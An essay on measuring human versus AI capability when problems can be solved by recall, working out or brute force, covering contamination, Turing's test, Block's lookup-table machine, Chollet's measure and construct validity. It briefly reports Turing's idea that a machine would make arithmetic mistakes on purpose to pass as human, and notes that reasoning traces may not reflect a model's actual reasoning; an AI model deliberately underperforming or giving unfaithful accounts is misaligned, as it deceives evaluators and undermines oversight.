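# Comparing human and AI capabilities when a task can be solved in different ways

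## One task, several ways to solve it

To compare human and AI capabilities, researchers usually give people and AI systems the same problems and use the difference in scores to estimate how far apart their abilities are. This estimate is less reliable when a problem can be solved in more than one way, because two solvers can get the same result by very different methods. This can happen even in school arithmetic.

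There are several ways to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and they all give 5,050 if done without a mistake. One person knows the formula n(n + 1)/2, puts in 100 and has the answer in seconds. Another has never seen the formula but notices that 1 + 100 and 2 + 99 both make 101, and that there are fifty such pairs, so they multiply 101 by 50. A third person starts at 1 and adds each number in turn, which takes 99 additions.

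Legend credits the pairing trick to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, as a schoolboy in the 1780s. Brian Hayes, in American Scientist's *Gauss's Day of Reckoning* (2006), collected over a hundred versions of the story and traced them to a memorial volume of 1856. In that account, Gauss put his slate on the table before anyone else, with a single number on it, which was correct. The account doesn't mention the numbers from 1 to 100 or any pairs. Later authors added different methods. Some have Gauss fold the series in the middle and add the ends. Others have him write it out forwards and backwards, add the two rows and halve the total, or multiply the average, 50½, by 100. The formulas are equivalent, as Hayes points out, but the reasoning behind them differs, and the number on the slate doesn't show which method Gauss used.

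### Terms

A *solution strategy* is the kind of process a solver uses to reach an answer. *Recall* means retrieving a stored answer, theorem or method that fits the problem, as the person with the formula does. *Working out* means constructing a solution the solver had not stored, as the person who spots the pairs does. *Brute-force search* means going through many routine steps or cases without an idea that shortens the work, as in adding the numbers one at a time. Guessing is also a strategy, and it earns points on multiple-choice tests.

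These methods can blend into one another. Hayes invites readers to add the numbers from 1 to 100 the long way and reports that it is hard to keep doing it that way. The first ten numbers add up to 55, the next ten to 155, and the next ten to 255. By then most people who started with brute force have noticed that each sum is 100 more than the last, and have begun to reason about the problem.

The same solver may also switch between strategies. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes a model of children's addition that psychologists had accepted for fifteen years. According to the model, first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number, so they solve 3 + 6 by counting "6, 7, 8, 9". The evidence was that their solution times rise in a straight line with the smaller number. Siegler's own data showed the same straight line when averaged over all trials, even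 though the children reported counting up on only 36% of them. When asked how they got their answers, the children described five approaches, and most used at least three. Their solution times supported these reports. The model explained 86% of the variance in times on trials where children said they had counted up, but always less than 40% on trials where they reported something else.

*Capability* here means what a person or AI system can reliably do under stated conditions, such as a time limit, a set of tools or a number of attempts. People disagree about whether the method should be one of those conditions. The *capability gap* is the difference between human and AI capability, which people try to estimate by comparing scores.

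Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a system knows, from *performance*, what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes this distinction from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. A native speaker who once says "swimmed" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so the dropping may only reflect poor motor control. Firestone is mainly concerned with cases like these, where a superficial constraint makes two minds look more different than they are. He also notes that a human and a machine can perform alike for different underlying reasons. This happens easily when a task has several solutions.

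### What one score leaves open

In Siegler's computer simulation of children's arithmetic, the program can state an answer from memory if the association is strong enough, and otherwise chooses again among its strategies, counting included. A stripped-down version of this arrangement gives a simple model of a test score. Let r be the chance that a solver recalls the solution to a problem, and let c be the chance that the solver works it out when recall fails. The expected score is then

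P = r + (1 − r)c.

The first term counts the problems the solver recalls. The second takes the remaining share, 1 − r, and counts the fraction c of it that the solver manages to work out. With made-up figures for one human and two AI models:

| Solver | r | c | Score P | Points from recall | Points from working out | Score where nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 10 | 45 | 0.50 |
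| Model A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 60 | 8 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 20 | 48 | 0.60 |

Both models score 13 points higher than the human. On equally hard problems that none of them can recall, r is zero and the score equals c, so Model A scores 30 points below the human and Model B scores 10 points above.

The same score can fit many values of c. Solving the formula for c gives c = (P − r)/(1 − r), so a score of 0.68 fits any c from 0 to 0.68. At c = 0, the solver recalls 68% of the problems and can work out none of the others. At c = 0.68, it recalls none. The human's 0.55 likewise fits any c from 0 to 0.55. Based on the two scores alone, the AI could be anywhere from 68 points better than the human at working problems out to 55 points worse. Within the model, a score does set an upper limit on c, because P − c equals r(1 − c), which is never negative. A solver would therefore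 do no better on unrecallable problems of the same difficulty than on the original test.

Philosophers of science call this situation *underdetermination*, meaning that the same observations fit several incompatible explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The bill rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange with eight apples or two oranges with six apples, among other combinations. There is one equation with two unknowns, as with r and c. The entry separates cases in which only the evidence at hand fails to decide from cases in which all possible evidence would fail. The shopping bill and a single test score both belong to the first, milder kind, in which more evidence can help. For example, counting eight pieces of fruit in the bag would show that two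 are oranges.

Developers compare AI systems using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls answer accuracy on benchmarks an "underdetermined proxy" for reasoning, because correct answers can also come from test items in the training data or from shortcuts that work only on one benchmark. Failures can also have several causes. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated agent that fails to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. The agent may not understand that hidden things still exist, may have lost track of which wall hid the reward, or may steer badly. The paper's analysis of 68 agents from a competition found some with similar overall results but quite different levels of the underlying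 abilities.

This matters because r does not seem to be close to zero in practice. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports on twelve language models that answered medical questions. The models were more accurate on questions whose text they could reconstruct, by an average of 7.4 percentage points in multiple choice and 14.5 points without the answer options. One possible reason the options shrink the effect is that they raise c by letting a model eliminate choices or guess. In the formula, recall adds r(1 − c) to a score, which gets smaller as c grows. However, the questions a model can reconstruct are probably ones that many websites and textbooks repeat. Those questions may also be easier, in which case part of the gap would remain even if the models had memorized nothing.

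### A second set of problems

The counterpart of counting the fruit is a second test. Suppose the human and the models also attempt a set of problems that match the original ones in every respect except that no solver has seen them. The score on that set is c, and the share of recall on the original test follows:

r = (P − c)/(1 − c).

For Model A this is (0.68 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.60. For Model B it is (0.68 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.20.

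Psychologists of memory have used the same algebra for decades. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, recounts how Larry Jacoby started from the principle that no task is "process pure" and developed the "process dissociation procedure", which splits a memory score into two parts. *Recognition memory in amnestic-mild cognitive impairment* describes one version. Participants study words in red or green, then see words in white and have to say "old" only to those they studied in, for instance, green. They may say "old" to a green word because they recollect its colour or, failing that, because the word feels familiar. They say "old" to a red word only when they fail to recollect its colour and the word feels familiar. The difference between the two rates of "old" answers therefore gives recollection, R, and the rate for red words divided by 1 − R gives familiarity, F. Rearranged,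 the rate for green words is R + (1 − R)F, which is the formula for P with other letters. Jacoby got his second equation from a condition in which the two processes lead to opposite answers, whereas a set of new problems provides one by removing one of the processes.

Balota also notes that the procedure needs strong assumptions, including that the two processes are independent. Psychologists have long argued over these assumptions, and the formula for r and c needs similar ones.

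The most obvious assumption is that the two sets of problems are equally difficult. If the new set is somewhat harder, so that Model B solves 52% of it instead of the 60% it would solve on a properly matched set, the calculation gives r = 0.33 instead of 0.20, and the model looks more dependent on memory than it is. The comparison of c with the human's is less affected, provided that the human takes the same new set and it is harder for both to the same degree. This is a second form of underdetermination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the physicist Pierre Duhem. A hypothesis can be tested only together with background assumptions, so a surprising result does not show whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is wrong. When a model drops from 68% to 20% on new problems, it may have been recalling the old answers, or the new problems may be harder.

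The formula also assumes that recall is unrelated to difficulty. Suppose half the problems on a test are easy and half are hard. A solver can work out 90% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, and recalls 40% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. Overall, the solver recalls 20% of the problems (r = 0.20) and can work out 50% (c = 0.50). The score is 0.52, from which the formula gives r = 0.04, a fifth of the true value. If the solver had instead recalled 40% of the hard problems and none of the easy ones, the score would have been 0.68 and the estimate 0.36. Siegler's findings on children give some reason to expect underestimates, at least in people. Problems that were hard for the children to calculate early on were also harder for them to retrieve later, since a child who keeps miscalculating 8 × 4 has fewer chances to associate it with 32.

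The model also has no category for partial recall. Someone who remembers only the number 5,050 gets no help from it when asked for the sum from 1 to 80. The formula n(n + 1)/2 covers that case, but it does not by itself cover 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19 + 23 + 27. Someone who remembers that an evenly spaced series adds up to its average times the number of terms can get 15 × 7 = 105 almost immediately, without having seen the problem or its answer before. The model must count this success under either r or c, and neither quite fits. On a new set of problems it counts under c, so c includes a good deal of memory for methods. The assumption that every success belongs under one or the other is probably the model's most damaging, because nearly all skilled problem-solving, human or artificial, relies on methods that somebody else found.

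Recall can also produce a wrong answer, which the formula leaves out. In Siegler's account, children associate 5 + 3 with 6, 7 and 9 as well as with 8, and a child who confidently recalls a wrong answer gives it without counting. Memory can therefore lower a score. *The Riddle Riddle (2026)* found this in language models on riddles whose memorized answer no longer applied.

Finally, when a solver is very good, a small error in measuring c can greatly change the estimate of r. With a score of 0.96, the formula gives r = 0.20 if c is 0.95, but r = 0.33 if c is 0.94. A solver who can work out everything gets full marks whatever the value of r, so we can't tell from the score how much came from memory.

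### What counts as new

The whole calculation depends on problems that nobody can recall, but a problem that is new to a person may not be new to a model trained on most published text. A puzzle printed in an obscure journal fifty years ago is new to almost everyone alive, but it may be in the model's training data. To be plausibly new to both, a problem generally has to be written after the model's training or kept out of the training data. Even then, it may closely resemble thousands of problems in that data.

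Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two ways in which earlier exposure can spoil a test. In *test data contamination*, the training data contain the test items or near copies, so the test measures memorization, which they define narrowly as near-exact reproduction of text. In *task contamination*, the training data contain the benchmark's practice examples but not the test items. They imagine one model that has seen 3 school-style maths questions and another that has seen 10,000. A question new to both may still take the first model several steps of adaptive reasoning, while the second can just complete a familiar pattern, which they compare to muscle memory.

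The same analysis applies to people. A competitor who has practised on past papers is closer to the case of the 10,000 when she sits next year's paper, while an equally able person from another field is in the case of the 3. So c depends on how far the problems are from what the solver has already seen, and is not a fixed property of the solver. It is hard to guarantee that a set of problems is equally unfamiliar to a person and a model, because nobody counts the problems a person has seen and most developers do not publish their training data. An estimate of c should therefore specify in what sense the problems are new.

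Even people who know the exact values of r and c for the human and Model A can disagree about whether the model is 13 points ahead or 30 points behind. Some hold that only results count, so a model that reliably gets more problems right is more capable, whatever method it uses. Others hold that the method determines what the test measured, so points from recall are evidence about memory and points from working out the answer are evidence about something else. A third view is that human methods are not the standard, and that an AI system's way of solving a problem can be unlike any person's without being worth less. Others would replace the single total with separate measures of recall, working out and any other abilities the task draws on.

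## The view that only results count

If only results count, Model A and Model B are equally capable on the test above, even though Model A recalls most of its answers. Someone who holds this view can accept that the models work differently without counting that as a difference in capability.

### Turing's test

The mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known argument for keeping these questions apart in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The typed messages conceal the players' looks and voices,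 and also how they arrive at their replies.

Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, so it could fail his test just for being unlike a person. He thought this objection was very strong, but that nobody need worry about it if a machine does pass. Failing the test therefore proves little about whether a machine can think, but if it passes, its method doesn't matter.

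Another objection came from a 1949 lecture by Professor Jefferson, who required a machine to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not "by the chance fall of symbols". Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could be sure that other people think, since we can observe only their behaviour. He also compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the author answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner checks for rote learning by asking for more results, without seeing what happens inside the student or the machine.

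Turing also noticed that people tend to think less of a machine's achievement once they hear how the machine could do it, because the method has to be mechanical and they find that "really rather base". He answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from what they were taught or from well-known general principles. A rule that gave no credit for recall and routine would disqualify a lot of human work.

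The game itself is a poor measure of capability, though, because it can penalize correct answers that a test of results would reward. One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34957 to 70764. The reply comes after about 30 seconds and is 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he explains later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

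### Capabilities and processes

In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind agree with Turing that what a machine can do is a separate question from whether it thinks, but they do not adopt his test. They point out that language models already pass some versions of it, and that it often shows how easy people are to fool. They prefer to ask what a machine can do because that is easier to measure and matters more for the system's effects on the world. After reviewing nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks, they propose six principles. The first is to focus on "Capabilities, not Processes", which means an AGI would not need to understand things as people do, or to be conscious.

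"Levels of AGI" ranks systems by comparing their performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system performs at least at the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Among systems built for a single kind of task, the paper rates both Deep Blue and AlphaGo as Virtuoso, regardless of their quite different methods. Deep Blue played chess mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, while AlphaGo played Go with neural networks that had learned which moves were worth searching.

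The principle is partly practical, since processes cannot yet be measured. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that research into the inner workings of models may one day make this possible, and that such measures could be relevant to future definitions of AGI.

Measuring results has also turned out to be harder than the principle suggests. Morris and colleagues do not propose a benchmark, and they leave open which tasks it should contain and what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises them for listing requirements for future tests without supplying a test that anyone could run. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their levels, still finds it unclear how to tell how far AI systems are from human abilities. These are difficulties in applying the view, and measuring processes would raise most of them too.

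### Users, employers and risk assessors

Someone who needs a program repaired benefits as much from a fix the model recalls as from one it works out. Employers are in much the same position. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act largely on their own and outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and Morris and colleagues consider it a strength that this definition ignores the underlying mechanism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also notes the definition's emphasis on measurable performance, but adds that it does not settle which tasks qualify or what "most" means.

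A more sophisticated process does not always give a better result. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) describes an experiment with a swarm of robots that handled boxes. The experimenters varied how precisely the robots could locate a box, and whether they could only detect faults in themselves or also diagnose them. The robots with the most information of both kinds were not the most efficient, so a buyer who chose a swarm for the sophistication of its inner workings would not have got the most efficient one.

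The argument is probably strongest for harmful results. An AI system that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether it found the weakness through a new idea, remembered it from a published report or tried a million inputs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that policy decisions depend on progress in a few dangerous capabilities, not on whether a system counts as AGI. According to the paper, a system could threaten national security while still being unable to fold clothes. The capabilities it names are highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research and development. The word "autonomous" rules out human help, but none of the three descriptions restricts how the system gets its results.

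Developers have written safety policies that follow a similar pattern. The AI company Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. As Morris and colleagues describe it, the policy defines safety levels, identifies the dangerous capabilities that may come with each, and sets out how the company should contain or deploy systems at that level.

Risk assessors have one reason to ask whether a model is recalling its answer. If the model only repeats a procedure from a public textbook, an attacker could have found the procedure without it, so the model adds less danger than it appears to. But this still compares results, because it compares what the attacker can do with the model and without it.

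How reliable a system has to be also depends on what is at stake. A program that gets the payroll right 5% of the time is useless to an employer, but a 5% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can check each result and try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Judging only by results, an employer could therefore consider a model incapable while someone assessing the risk of attacks considers the same model capable.

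### A machine with all the answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that results alone do not determine whether a system is intelligent. He defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in intelligence.

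Block's example is a machine that can converse like an intelligent person but answers from a vast stored table. Suppose programmers have written out every sensible conversation that fits into the time allowed for a test. At each turn, the machine just finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the words typed so far and prints the next line. In the terms of the earlier model, r is 1, and c could be zero without anyone noticing. Most people would hesitate to call this machine intelligent, though its results would be as good as a person's.

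A common reply is that nobody could build the table, because its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Suppose the interrogator has, on average, ten sensible choices for each word. The table needs only one reply to each series of questions, so the number of entries depends only on the interrogator's words, and n words allow 10ⁿ series. At 80 words, which is a few questions, the table needs about as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe, and at 160 words it needs the square of that number. Turing calculated that 100 sheets of paper, with 50 lines to a sheet and 30 digits to a line, can be filled in 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways.

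A real machine that keeps up a long, open conversation therefore cannot be using a table like Block's, and must produce many of its replies from something much smaller than a list of them. Passing Turing's test is thus better evidence about a machine's method than Block's example might suggest. It does not show that the machine works everything out, since it could still put together remembered phrases and arguments, as people also do.

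The reply also helps little with shorter or more restricted tests, because a table of their answers can be small enough to store. A benchmark of 500 fixed questions needs only 500 entries. A table could even cover addition questions like Turing's, which use five-digit numbers. The 90,000 five-digit numbers form 8.1 billion ordered pairs, and at six bytes each the sums would take up about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. With twenty-digit numbers there would be 8.1 × 10³⁹ pairs, and no stored table could hold the sums.

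The size of the table doesn't answer Block's philosophical claim either, because his argument only requires that the machine be conceivable, not that anyone could build it. If intelligence were only a matter of behaviour, the machine would be intelligent however many atoms it required. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine does lack intelligence, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is right, a purely behavioural standard could still rule the machine out.

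How much this matters for measuring capability depends on what Turing and his successors were claiming. In a later chapter, Block reads Turing as offering a behaviourist definition of intelligence. That reading fits poorly with Turing's remark that the original question was too meaningless to discuss, which suggests that he wanted to replace the question rather than define its terms. Someone who makes claims only about capability can say that Block's machine can hold a conversation of the given length, and leave open whether it is intelligent. Morris and colleagues have a little more to explain, because they describe their levels as ranking "intelligence", although they say explicitly that an AGI need not think in a human way.

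### What "reliably" covers

So far, "reliably" could just mean that a system succeeds repeatedly on the same problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability in roughly this way. A model has some probability P(q) of solving each task q, and the task is within its capability only if P(q) reaches a threshold δ. The threshold is meant to separate stable ability from "lucky guesses". It excludes luck, but a model that has memorised the answer to q can still reach the threshold by recalling that answer every time.

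Meertens and colleagues adopt a stricter analysis from Harding and Sharadin (2024). On this analysis, a model has a capability if, under some suitable set of conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tries". A model may not have intentions, so it "tries" to add two numbers if adding them is the best explanation of its output. One way to check is to change the question. A model that answers 72 when asked for 47 + 25 should answer 73 when the 47 becomes a 48, and should still answer 72 when asked for "the sum of" 47 and 25. A model instructed to answer 72 to everything gets the original question right by coincidence but fails the first check, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

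The word "tries" also means that some failures don't count against a model. Suppose a model is given 200 addition problems, refuses 50 of them, and solves 147 of the other 150. It scores 73.5% overall but 98% on the problems it tries, and the 98% is the better guide to whether it can add. If it had tried only three problems and solved them all, the evidence that it can add would be much weaker.

This view still counts only results, but it includes the results a model would get on different questions. A model that has memorised a benchmark and fails on new questions of the same kind lacks the general capability, though it may have a narrower one. For example, if a hotel's guests only ever ask the same 300 questions, a system that has memorised 300 good answers can do the job. A solver that had memorised every possible case would have the general capability, and by the same reasoning Block's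 machine would be able to converse.

Morris and colleagues also want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, and they would credit a system with generality only if it passes the new tasks too. They want tests of the ability to learn new skills as well, because nobody can prepare a system for every use in advance. This ability is central to François Chollet's definition of intelligence.

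Once unseen tasks count, an employer who cares only about results has a reason to ask about method. Let n be the share of future problems that no solver can recall, and let the rest be like those on the original test. If the new problems are equally hard, the expected score is

(1 − n)P + nc = P − n(P − c).

For Model A this is 0.68 − 0.48n, for Model B 0.68 − 0.08n, and for the human 0.55 − 0.05n. Model B's figure is always higher than the human's, but Model A's is lower once n exceeds 0.13/0.43, or about 30%. So an employer whose work is mostly routine can treat the two models as equals, while one who expects 40% of the problems to be new should prefer the human to Model A.

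On this view, the method matters only as evidence about later results, and more testing can often replace that evidence. An employer who has tried Model A on enough new problems knows how well it does on them, and gains little by learning that it relies on memory. Testing helps less when nobody knows in advance what conditions a system will face. Meertens and colleagues give this as their reason for evaluating abilities even in many specialised systems, since isolated successes are weak evidence of how a system will behave outside controlled conditions or when something goes wrong. In a hospital or a power station, the failures that matter most may be too rare or too dangerous to produce in a test, so knowing how the system reaches its answers may be the best available guide to what it will do.

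## The view that the method decides what was measured

For an employer, Model A's reliance on memory matters only if it leads to worse results later. Others object to the score itself because they think 60 of Model A's 68 points measure memory, 8 measure reasoning, and the total measures neither.

### What a recalled answer shows

A question tests reasoning only if someone who reasons well is more likely to get it right than someone who doesn't. A solver who has memorized the answer will get the question right regardless of how well they reason. A correct answer that comes from recall is therefore no evidence for or against the solver's ability to reason, however hard the question is.

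Testers usually don't know which answers came from recall, but the earlier formula shows how much recall weakens the evidence from a right answer. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a solver can work out half of the problems it does not recall (c = 0.5) or none of them (c = 0). If the solver recalls 10% of the problems, the chance of a right answer is 0.55 when c = 0.5 and 0.10 when c = 0, a ratio of 5.5. If it recalls 60%, the chances are 0.80 and 0.60, a ratio of only 1.33. About six right answers from a solver that recalls 60% therefore provide as much evidence as one from a solver that recalls 10%, since 1.33⁶ is roughly 5.5. Wrong answers are equally informative for both solvers, because in this model they happen only after recall has failed.

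### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) explains why people readily treat skill as a sign of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using a general ability that they could have used to learn many other skills. This inference fails for a chess program because its makers can build the skill in directly. After Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers had learned little about human thought, and neither the program nor their knowledge of how to build it was useful for anything except similar board games.

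Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill by building in prior knowledge or by adding training data. An engineer can write a chatbot by anticipating every question and supplying each answer, but then the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. To illustrate the use of training data, Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game along with a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. More data does not make this program any better at generalizing, but with enough stored situations it could play any video game well.

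His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. His full formula averages over many tasks and possible courses of training. In simplified form, each task contributes the expected value of

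(skill × generalization) / (priors + experience).

*Skill* is the level the system reaches on the task after training. Chollet defines the other terms using the shortest computer program that solves the task well enough. *Priors* are the fraction of this program that the system's starting state already provides. *Experience* is the amount of relevant new information the system receives in training, relative to the length of that program. Information the system fails to absorb counts again when it is repeated, so a slow learner accumulates more experience. *Generalization* is the difficulty of going beyond the training, measured as the fraction of the solution that is still missing, given the starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. If that program also solves the test, the difficulty is zero. Chollet then weights each task by how much people value skill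 at it.

Here are made-up figures for three systems on one task:

| System | Skill | Generalization | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Slow learner | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Preprogrammed system | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, so their test scores are equal. But the slow learner needed the same lessons several times, so its priors and experience add up to 1.00 instead of 0.50, which halves its result. The preprogrammed system gets zero no matter how skilled it is, because its starting state leaves nothing to generalize. Block's conversation machine would get zero for the same reason.

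Nobody can calculate these values for a real system, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet offers the definition as a useful guide for research and says that other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

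The formula also doesn't measure what an employer wants to know. A surgeon performing an operation for the thousandth time shows little intelligence by this measure, but patients would still be right to choose her. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is a perfectly appropriate measure when the task, exactly as specified, is all that anyone wants from the system. He disagrees with people who take strong play at chess or Dota 2 as a sign of broader ability.

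### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from two simpler ways of getting a right answer, one of which is memorization. Their example is a question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and a person who has never come across the term could not derive it from the question.

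They call the other *comprehension*, by which they mean learned associations that still work when someone rephrases the question. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. In their example, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". The association between "people" and "populated" is enough to find the answer.

They define *reasoning* as a search through intermediate steps in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the solver has found so far. Their example is a question that asks for the flaw in a report. The report says that a special programme for children aged three to five improved their chances at school, and concludes that a similar programme would help all children. According to the answer key, the investigators did not realize that many of the children had previously received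 another education. To see this, a solver has to consider how each option would affect the argument.

Nwadike and colleagues say that answering this question takes more than memorization and comprehension. That may be true for someone seeing it for the first time, but a model could have memorized the answer because the question comes from a published dataset. Their three categories therefore fit ways of answering a question better than types of question.

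People who agree that the method matters can still disagree about which methods deserve credit. If reasoning means choosing the next step based on what has been found so far, Deep Blue's search seems to count, because it abandons a line of play after finding a strong reply. By Chollet's formula, Deep Blue shows almost no intelligence, because its programmers supplied nearly everything it needed.

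Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to evaluate the process as well as the answer, because the answer alone does little to explain why a model succeeded or failed. In a well-known example from school mathematics, a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. A teacher who sees the working can catch the mistake on the first problem.

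An AI model's equivalent of the pupil's working is its *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before it answers. Nwadike and colleagues propose two standards for a trace. It is *valid* if each step is correct and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It is *faithful* if it reflects the information the model actually relied on. They suggest checking faithfulness by changing a step that should affect the solution and seeing whether the answer changes.

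One objection is that a trace may be a justification that has little to do with how the model found its answer. Nwadike and colleagues accept that this happens and treat faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning as something to measure and improve. The length of a trace is also a poor guide to how much reasoning a problem needed. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

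### Valid for people, valid for models

Psychologists have long asked whether a test measures what they want it to measure, a property they call *construct validity*. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to tests of things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality, and recommends applying it to benchmarks of abstract abilities like reasoning. A test may look like a test of reasoning, which gives it *face validity*, and still measure something else.

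One way to find out what a test measures is to look at how people answer its questions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists this as one of five sources of evidence for validity, along with the content of the test, the patterns among the answers, their relation to other measures, and the consequences of interpreting the scores in a particular way. *Response-process evidence* concerns whether test takers use the mental operations that the interpretation of their scores assumes. Siegler's interviews with children about how they added are an example. If pupils secretly use calculators in a mental arithmetic test, the questions stay the same and the answers may all be right, but the scores no longer measure mental arithmetic.

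According to "From Prompts to Constructs", validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores rather than to the test itself, so the same questions can be valid for people and invalid for a model. The paper's example is a model that agrees with the statement "I worry about the future". In people, anxiety presupposes a lasting self and an experience of time, and researchers have not established that current language models have either. Similarly, interviews may show that a set of problems makes students reason, but they can't show whether a model that has the solutions in its training data reasons too.

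The strictest form of the principle is that a test measures an ability only if test takers use that ability to answer it. The list of five sources supports a weaker version. If a model's scores on a reasoning test also predicted its success on many unfamiliar problems, that would be some evidence that the test is valid, even if nobody knew how the model found its answers. Someone who cares only about results could accept this weaker version.

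### Chess masters and memory

If recall doesn't count as ability, much of human experts' ability seems not to count either. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (published in Dutch in 1946 and in English in 1965), he reported that grandmasters chose better moves than weaker but still skilled players, though they did not search much deeper or consider many more moves. The grandmasters were also far better at reconstructing a position from memory after seeing it for a few seconds.

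In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, for five seconds each. On the first attempt, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. As a control, Chase and Simon also showed them boards with the pieces placed at random, and the master did no better than the beginner. Later studies with more players found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards. But most of the master's advantage came from recognizing familiar groups of pieces, and researchers have estimated that masters know tens of thousands of these groups.

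Nobody concludes from this that grandmasters can't really play chess. People who care about the method can grant that recall is part of expertise and still ask how much of a score depends on it, and for whom. If a human and an AI system recall the same share r of the problems, the difference between their scores is

(1 − r)(c₁ − c₂),

where c₁ and c₂ are the fractions of the remaining problems that each can work out. Recall then makes the difference smaller but does not change who is ahead. When the shares differ, it can, as with the human and Model A, who owe 18% and 88% of their points to recall.

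The random boards work like a second set of problems that nobody can recall, because they remove the familiar patterns that players could remember. Chess masters also do more than remember, since most games soon leave the known openings and reach positions the players have never seen. Familiar patterns can suggest a move in these positions, but the player still has to check it. By Chollet's standard, a master's store of patterns is itself a sign of intelligence, because the master learned them from at most a few decades of play and study.

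This reply works, but it makes the objection to recall a matter of degree. It also casts doubt on a stronger claim by Chollet and colleagues, that AI reasoning depends on what a model knows, whereas human reasoning "is not similarly bound to knowledge". In chess, at least, people's strength seems to depend heavily on knowledge. A safer claim is that people usually need much less experience than AI systems do to acquire the knowledge they use.

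### ARC-AGI

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed so that recall would help as little as possible. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the official scores come from puzzles that the organizers keep private.

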